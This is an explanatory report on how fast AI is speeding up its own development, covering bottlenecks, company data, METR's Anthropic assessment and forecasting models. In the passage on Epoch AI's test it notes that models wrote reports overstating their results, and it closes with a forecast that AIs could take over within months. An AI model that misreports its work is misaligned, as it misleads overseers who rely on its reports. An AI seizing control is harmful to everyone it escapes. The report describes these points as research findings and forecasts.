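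Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each round of AI improvement can take. Some rounds take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the software that connects it to its tools. But these changes affect a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research, and their gains would probably soon run out if nothing else changed. Better training methods take months per round, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades. Ord suggests that progress might first accelerate as machines replace people and shorten the rounds, then continue at a high but steady growth rate, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit.

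None of this rules out a fast takeoff. Ord points out that if progress became ten times as fast as it is today, without accelerating further, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at today's rate. The length of a round is worth measuring, and Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report it.

### Training runs

Training is probably the most important slow step now. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can take three months or more. In their example, software efficiency eventually doubles about every two weeks. At that pace, a model that took three months to train would be about six doublings out of date when finished.

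A company could shorten its training runs, but cutting a run from three months to one week on the same chips leaves about a thirteenth of the computation. Efficiency would then have to double nearly four times for the model to reach the same ability, and the company could otherwise have used those gains to make the model better. Long training runs would therefore slow an explosion but not necessarily stop it.

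Developers can also improve a finished model, for instance with further training or better tools, instead of training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would limit progress. Forethought's paper on whether automation would cause an intelligence explosion treats months-long training and fixed computing power as the two main obstacles. Forethought expects both to slow progress but thinks there are plausible ways around them.

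### Too many researchers at once

A company can often get more done in the same time by hiring more people, but there are limits. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers joining the team today could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

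The standard model puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. It allows for duplicated effort, but each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion. If λ is 0.6, ten thousand times as many researchers make progress about 250 times as fast, whether a company starts with two thousand or two billion. Trammell finds this implausible and adds a limit, which better technology can raise, for example by coordinating teams of AI agents more effectively.

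The outcome after full automation then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the standard result is unchanged. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 is therefore no longer enough to predict an explosion from software alone, though an r below 1 still rules one out.

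The ceiling has two causes. First, some calculations in an experiment can't begin until earlier ones finish, so extra chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make each one faster. Second, researchers have to divide up the work and learn from each other's results. AIs that think faster than people, like those in Davidson and Houlden's simulations, would help with the second problem much more than the first.

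AIs might be far easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, without years of education or settling in. Trammell therefore expects switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-off jump in how many can work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it.

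Nobody knows how many AI agents can usefully work on a research problem at once. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for the same length of time, to see when extra agents stop helping. This seems worth doing, especially since most forecasts of an explosion depend on an enormous number of AI researchers working usefully at once.

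### Data and slow feedback

Language models learned much of what they know from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, new text will probably appear too slowly to keep AI improving even at today's pace. Human experts can write extra examples, but they may struggle to demonstrate how to do something better than any human can.

In mathematics and programming, developers have found another source of data. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from the successful attempts. This method needs no human examples, so it can keep improving models past human ability. It does need a quick and reliable way to check results, which is available in much of AI research.

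Other fields depend on slower events in the world. The blog post *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Of the six parts of its system, only the one that designs the drugs is AI in this sense. The others include rapid chemical synthesis and tests on cells and mice. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

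The example shows that money and planning can greatly shorten feedback. But a ten-minute software test can run more than 50,000 times a year on one machine, while a 24-hour test can run only 365 times on one production line. Experiments on living things also give noisier results. Halving the random error in an average takes four times as many measurements, so noise can make slow feedback even slower. A good simulation would avoid some of this delay, but developers need real-world data to tell whether it is good.

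An explosion could therefore be very uneven. AI might become superhuman at improving software and proving theorems while still learning slowly about medicine, or which business strategies work over several years. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited computing power might not produce an AI that excels where there is no clear way to score its answers. Slow or unclear feedback in some fields would probably do little to prevent a software explosion, because AI research has such good feedback. It could do much more to delay superintelligence, which requires AI to be better than people at nearly everything.

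### Slowing down on purpose

Developers could also choose to go more slowly. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

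In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project considers Dario's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. The delay affects only one stage of work at one company, while its rivals carry on and its own researchers can still use the models they have.

A rule that applied to every new model would do more. Amodei has proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is limited because research continues during each wait with the previous model, which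 is only slightly worse.

Amodei argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risks. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide that much time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is harsher and compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

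Much longer delays are possible in principle, since every stage of building AI depends on people who could decide to stop. But getting competitors to stop too is difficult. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

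## How much is AI speeding up its own development now?

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own work AI does, and these are large and rising quickly. They don't directly measure how much faster AI is improving. The best estimate so far comes from Anthropic, which found that its own pace of progress has roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI, but it withheld most of the key evidence.

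### What AI does inside the companies

By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

Research involves much more than code. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. People did or closely supervised the rest.

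OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how long agents spend working. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

An agent's workday is not equivalent to a person's, because an agent can spend hours on something that turns out to be useless. People also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI found that very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, so people were still deciding what to work on.

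Some of OpenAI's evidence comes closer to measuring research itself. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. Researchers also asked colleagues for less technical help. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions, and one team stopped holding them to work on other improvements. These changes suggest that agents are removing some delays, but they don't show how much faster research is going overall.

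### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines of code a day, and an AI adds 400 lines of charts and test scripts that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. The AI now writes 80% of the code, but the engineer's original work is no faster. Redwood Research made a similar argument in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), and guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code.

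Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times the engineer's entire earlier output. Engineers probably aren't typing more than they did before they had Claude. Anthropic explains that the remainder includes automatically generated code and lines its tracking system misses. It also says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

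Work that would not have been done without AI can still be valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years for the same work. But Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to it for four years, so counting this as four years saved would exaggerate the benefit. In a survey published in May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to deal with this problem by asking AI users separately how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work.

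Even if we knew exactly what share of the work AI does, we still wouldn't know how fast the rest gets done. If AI instantly did 26% of a project and the other 74% took as long as before, the project would go only 1.35 times as fast. The remaining work can also slow down. At Anthropic, human review has become a bottleneck because code now arrives faster than people can check it.

In a July 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between running AI researchers, testing their ideas and training the next model, all of which need computing power. A company could increase AI's share of the work by running more agents and still gain little if that left too few chips for experiments. Chan and colleagues cite that paper when they say that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but were probably approaching it with newer systems.

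In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with a model called Claude Mythos Preview than with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded from the eightfold increase in code that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher could achieve. That calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and others at METR disagree with it.

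A controlled trial would be better, but trials have become difficult to run. METR's early-2025 trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Its February 2026 progress report describes new data that point to a speed-up, but METR explained that month that it could not measure the speed-up properly. Many programmers would no longer do half of their tasks without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The new data therefore left out the people and tasks that AI helps most, so the estimated speed-up was probably too low.

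### A doubling at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, who took no payment from Anthropic, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

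The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many standard tests into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the range of results:

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
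| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Combined with the main estimate, this would mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

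Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the reasons for the 80% estimate. But METR's finding does not seem to come from its prior expectations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress this year to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast.

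Anthropic's own estimate was similar, though the public version sounded more reassuring. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under a twofold speedup, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

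The doubling could also have come from reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic might have got the same benefit later. If AI assistance were the main cause, one might expect OpenAI, which also uses agents heavily, to have sped up a second time.

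This is a good reason to doubt that AI caused most of the doubling, and it fits the smaller figure of 1.4 for all developers together. METR thinks that other factors probably played a part in late 2025, but that AI is the main reason progress has *stayed* fast. The public data are not enough to settle this. The objection also does not cast doubt on the doubling itself.

### How much faster are the researchers?

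If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

AI improves through better software and more computing power. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software progress must triple, from one unit to three, for overall progress to double. If software normally contributes two-thirds of the total, software progress must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

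Finding software improvements takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of computing power for experiments has not sped up, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast to double or triple software progress. They would also use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace would take still more labour. Cotra's final guess is that they would have to work about ten times as fast. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

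It is very uncertain, however, how much gains in researchers' productivity speed up overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. It quotes Anthropic's view that a doubling would take a gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times what the company observed. If Anthropic was right, even a twelvefold gain would be far too small, and something else must have caused much of the doubling.

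Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the finding to suggest that a moderate improvement in AI produced a large increase in useful research labour, and that the extra labour sped up progress without running into a severe shortage of chips. This counts against the more extreme claims about bottlenecks in the feedback loop. If σ were 0.5, for instance, tripling software progress through labour alone would be very hard, as in the earlier example where unlimited labour only doubled research effort.

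But chips could still become a bottleneck later. Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout the period, whereas a software intelligence explosion has to keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed its analysis of this as well. Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is probably much closer than it had seemed, and that an explosion afterwards is only moderately more likely. This seems right, because the finding is about research that still involves people, and most of the disagreement about explosions concerns what happens after AI research is fully automated.

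### Loss is falling seven times faster

Another measure of progress is pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen before. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The record covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

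Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate for METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and has risen by about 17% a year since.

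This does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, describes a December research note in which METR tries to explain why the loss data break sharply from their old trend while two indexes of what models can do show no matching break. METR suggests that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens, so one model might be better at predicting the next token while another gains more from thinking at length. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says that it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

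Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Companies measure it before the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, and much of that gap came from reinforcement learning (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

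In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that loss started falling so quickly because OpenAI was catching up. The company had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together at once. OpenAI could then have used its large stock of new chips for several bigger training runs in quick succession. On this account, ordinary human research explains much of the rapid fall in loss, which should slow once the backlog is gone.

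gw does not claim that this is definitely true, but it is a simpler explanation than a sudden sevenfold gain from AI researchers. Pachocki's own comments fit it fairly well. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks that a burst of breakthroughs in training methods, partly due to AI, could come as early as 2027, which suggests that the main effect of AI on pretraining has yet to arrive. The choice of test may matter too, because models trained on more code would improve more on OpenAI's codebase than on other text. More data from other companies, on other kinds of text, would help to separate these explanations. Anthropic has now published its own loss curve, which is a start.

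### Longer tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it would succeed half the time.

Anthropic lists time horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR could determine only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what its tasks can measure. METR had already expanded its set of long tasks (those taking people eight hours or more) from 14 to 31 in January 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Models approached the limits of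 the expanded set within months, and METR warned in a November update that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

An AI with a 16-hour time horizon would fail about half of the tasks that take a person two working days, so a company can't rely on it to do such work without supervision. METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which is always much shorter and is more useful for deciding what an AI can do unsupervised. Even that is based on tasks with clear instructions and success criteria, which a lot of office work lacks.

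The trend in time horizons is still informative. They used to double about every seven months and now double about every four, or 1.75 times as often. This is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, but the two measures are not really independent, since both depend mainly on problems whose answers are easy to check.

Epoch AI found the same pattern in four measures of AI ability. The three that had accelerated mostly covered programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine learning problems, giving them only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on tasks like this. However, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected.

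### Can AI do the research itself?

AI research requires judgment about what to try next, as well as the ability to code for long stretches. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgment on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The AI designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so differences in programming ability did not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 needed about 43% as much computing power to do as well as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, making it 2.3 times as efficient. AI's efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

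Even if experiments, which need chips, are the main bottleneck, researchers who learn more than twice as much from each experiment would still speed up AI development.

Two other tests had much less impressive results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of originality.

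*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research questions from unpublished human papers. The agents did all the engineering successfully, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both.

The newest model had the best result, so a few months of progress may explain some of the difference. But the tests also measured different things. In *TasteVal*, someone had already chosen the problem and decided what counted as progress. Epoch AI required a new idea at least as good as one from a successful human team, and Kirgis and colleagues required work that would convince specialists. Current AI seems excellent at searching for improvements towards a fixed goal, but much less reliable at producing a new idea or judging its own work.

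Anthropic's internal results are similar. When asked to speed up a small training program, Claude Mythos Preview makes it run about 52 times as fast, whereas a skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. In another project, agents worked on how a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Results were scored from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97% using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose the problem and the scoring system, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

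Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done instead. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the person's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the person had done badly, so the 64% doesn't show superhuman judgement. In 127 other cases, where the person had made a good choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is therefore more meaningful than the 64%. Another Claude model judged the answers, which is a reason for some caution.

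### What AI has done in mathematics

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that AI can already outperform experts at some intellectual work. OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. In October 2026, the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch, a news site about scientific publishing. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

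Some of these results required designing new algorithms, which is close to what AI researchers do. Anthropic reports that one of its internal models, with no human input, found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem. The result refuted a well-known conjecture that no such algorithm could exist.

Two differences may help explain why AI can do this yet fail to match one recent training method. OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal models are stronger than the ones Epoch AI tested, and mathematical results are much easier to check. A computer can verify a formal proof without running any experiments, whereas a training method that looks good on paper may need weeks of computing before anyone knows whether it works.

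## When do forecasters expect it, and how good is their record?

In the most detailed recent forecasts, AI research becomes fully or almost fully automated between 2027 and the early 2030s. These dates change a lot. One group pushed its main date back by three to five years during 2025, then brought its forecasts sharply forward in 2026. Fewer forecasts cover how fast AI will improve after that point, and they rest on much less evidence.

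### Three stages to superintelligence

The December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project is probably the most elaborate attempt to forecast a takeoff. It splits the path to superintelligence into three stages and simulates them many times with different guesses for the uncertain quantities each time.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding, ending with an "automated coder" that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. The model estimates when this will happen by extending METR's time horizon trend to the task length an automated coder would need to manage. Nobody knows what that length is. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group, wonders whether an AI that succeeds at 80% of month-long tasks would be good enough, or whether the tasks would have to be 100 years long. The model also allows for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with the research, and for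 the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last.

The second stage automates "research taste", the skill of choosing good research directions, picking experiments and learning from results. An automated coder lets a company set up experiments faster, while better taste lets it learn more from each one. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human's taste and makes human researchers obsolete. This stage goes quickly if AI already has good taste when it masters coding, and slowly if the company is short of chips for experiments.

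The third stage is the feedback loop. With the median values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, better taste could not keep the loop accelerating on its own, with no extra chips and no better coding. Each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the one before, so if the first took three months, the fifth would take about six. But the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, each takes no more than 70% as long as the last, so the fifth would take three weeks or less.

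The model also estimates a date for an intermediate milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Those tasks would include managing a company. The model's forecasters say they convert research ability into general ability only very roughly, so the milestone that matters most for managers is one of the least well supported.

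With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the arrival of the automated coder. Lifland then moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. The full forecast gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three years. Kokotajlo didn't trust the model's dates very much, and trusted its estimates of speed even less.

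### Five years later, then several years sooner

The same group's earlier model, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, had been far more aggressive. Its main milestone was a superhuman coder, a stricter standard than the automated coder. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model put this milestone in January 2027 and the new one put it in December 2031. Very little of the five-year difference came from new evidence about AI:

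| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it masters coding | 2 years |
| New estimates for time horizons and other inputs | 1 year |
| Slower growth in chips and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need chips as well as researchers | 1 year |

The first change included fixing a bug and accounting for ideas getting harder to find, which the old model had done incorrectly without anyone noticing.

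Then the dates started to move earlier. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The two still differed partly because Kokotajlo thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months and Lifland thought every 4.5, according to AI Futures Project comments on the update.

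In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) brought their dates forward slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and added a method they prefer to time horizons. It uses "coding uplift", or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They subtract 1 from the uplift, so that no benefit counts as zero, and assume that the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate. In their median case, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 32. If the uplift is now 2, the remainder has to grow from 1 to 31, which takes five doublings. If the uplift is now 4, the remainder needs only 3.4 doublings. With a doubling time of six months, the two starting points give dates about nine months apart. This method is a big improvement on guessing which time horizon is long enough, but it depends on uplift, which companies have had great trouble measuring.

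The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

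METR's finding was a serious failure for the forecasters' model. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August version had given less than a 4% chance that AI alone would be making progress 1.7 times as fast by November. When the forecasters keep only the simulations that match METR's finding, the median date for a superhuman researcher becomes February 2027. That date relies on a small, unusually aggressive fraction of the simulations, from a model whose forecast had just missed. The forecasters looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion.

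Besides those simulations, the forecast draws on several simpler methods, such as extending the recent trend in research taste or in the share of Anthropic's work that AI does. These methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. But they rely on much of the same evidence, and the METR report influenced the forecasters more than any other source. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If reasoning models caused more of the doubling than METR thinks, several of the dates would move later together.

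### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, gets by with eight. It drops time horizons and tracks the share of research tasks that AI can do, f:

f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀/E)^v)

E is effective compute, or computing power multiplied by software efficiency. E₅₀ is the value of E at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v is how quickly automation increases as E grows.

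Going from 50% to 99% automation requires E to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so E would have to grow by a factor of between about 1,000 and 240 million. Kwa assumes that software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so E grows 13-fold a year. At that steady pace, the step from 50% to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. The full simulation also includes AI's help with research and a later slowdown in chips, and its median date for more than 99% automation is late 2032.

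Research output, R, depends on human labour, L, and computing power, C:

R = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ

As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so at 99% automation each person's labour counts for a hundred times as much. But because α is small, a hundredfold gain in labour raises research output only about 2.6 times, using values from the middle of Kwa's ranges. Most of the growth in output comes from more chips.

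This explains how the two models can give similar dates but very different takeoffs. In Kwa's model, AI never automates the last of the research, and superhuman taste never makes each experiment far more productive. Progress is still extremely fast, with 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, but there is no point at which the last human researcher becomes unnecessary and progress suddenly accelerates. Kwa therefore presents the result as a forecast of a date and says that takeoff could be faster if superhuman taste matters a lot.

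Forecasts also depend on how they treat time horizons. Kwa found that one AI Futures parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Removing the parameter makes the forecast steadier but not independent, because Kwa took the inputs partly from other forecasting models and partly from asking around. Kwa says that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people slow it down. Because the inputs aren't independent, this agreement between models is weaker support for the forecast than it sounds.

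Kwa also assumed that AI was making researchers between 1.33 and 2 times as productive in January 2026. Cotra guessed about ten times for October, which in this model means AI could already do 90% of the tasks. Starting from there, with a mid-range v and the same steady growth, AI would reach 99% in about mid-2029. The model's date therefore depends heavily on which estimate of present productivity it starts from.

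### Forecasts of a date and forecasts of a speed

Forecasters' dates are hard to compare because their milestones differ. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for machines being able to do every human occupation. Machines that could do the first could presumably do the second, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the question through.

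DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He means AI that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, a much lower bar than matching the best expert in every field. His colleague Demis Hassabis uses a stricter definition, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hassabis has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, according to *"It's Soon"* (2026) in The Free Press Journal.

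Dwarkesh Patel used to think that superintelligence would take most of a decade or longer to arrive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel gives AI's sudden progress in mathematics as a major reason for changing that view. The AI researcher Ege Erdil remains more sceptical in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published two weeks later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's view falls between those of Erdil and the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks that the project's dates have moved in the right direction, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

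| Forecaster, autumn 2026 | Forecast | Date or speed |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Over 50% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, provisionally 65% | Date |
| Hassabis | AGI within two to three years | Date |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027; 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 | Two dates, which together imply a good chance of a fast takeoff |
| Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Date |
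| Patel | AI equal to the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and to the best experts in every field by 2030 | Two dates, which imply a takeoff of a few years at most |
| Erdil | About 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Both |
| Erdil | Median of 2040 for full automation | Date |

Erdil's two numbers are compatible. Someone can think that the feedback loop has a one in five chance of working soon, and that if it doesn't, automating the whole economy will take a long time.

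In the AI Futures Model, takeoff tends to be faster when automation comes earlier. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a stronger feedback loop than the old *AI 2027* model assumed, about twice the proportion in all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure this pattern is right, because if automation comes late, companies will have accumulated far more chips by then, which might make the takeoff extremely fast.

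Even Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress very soon. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

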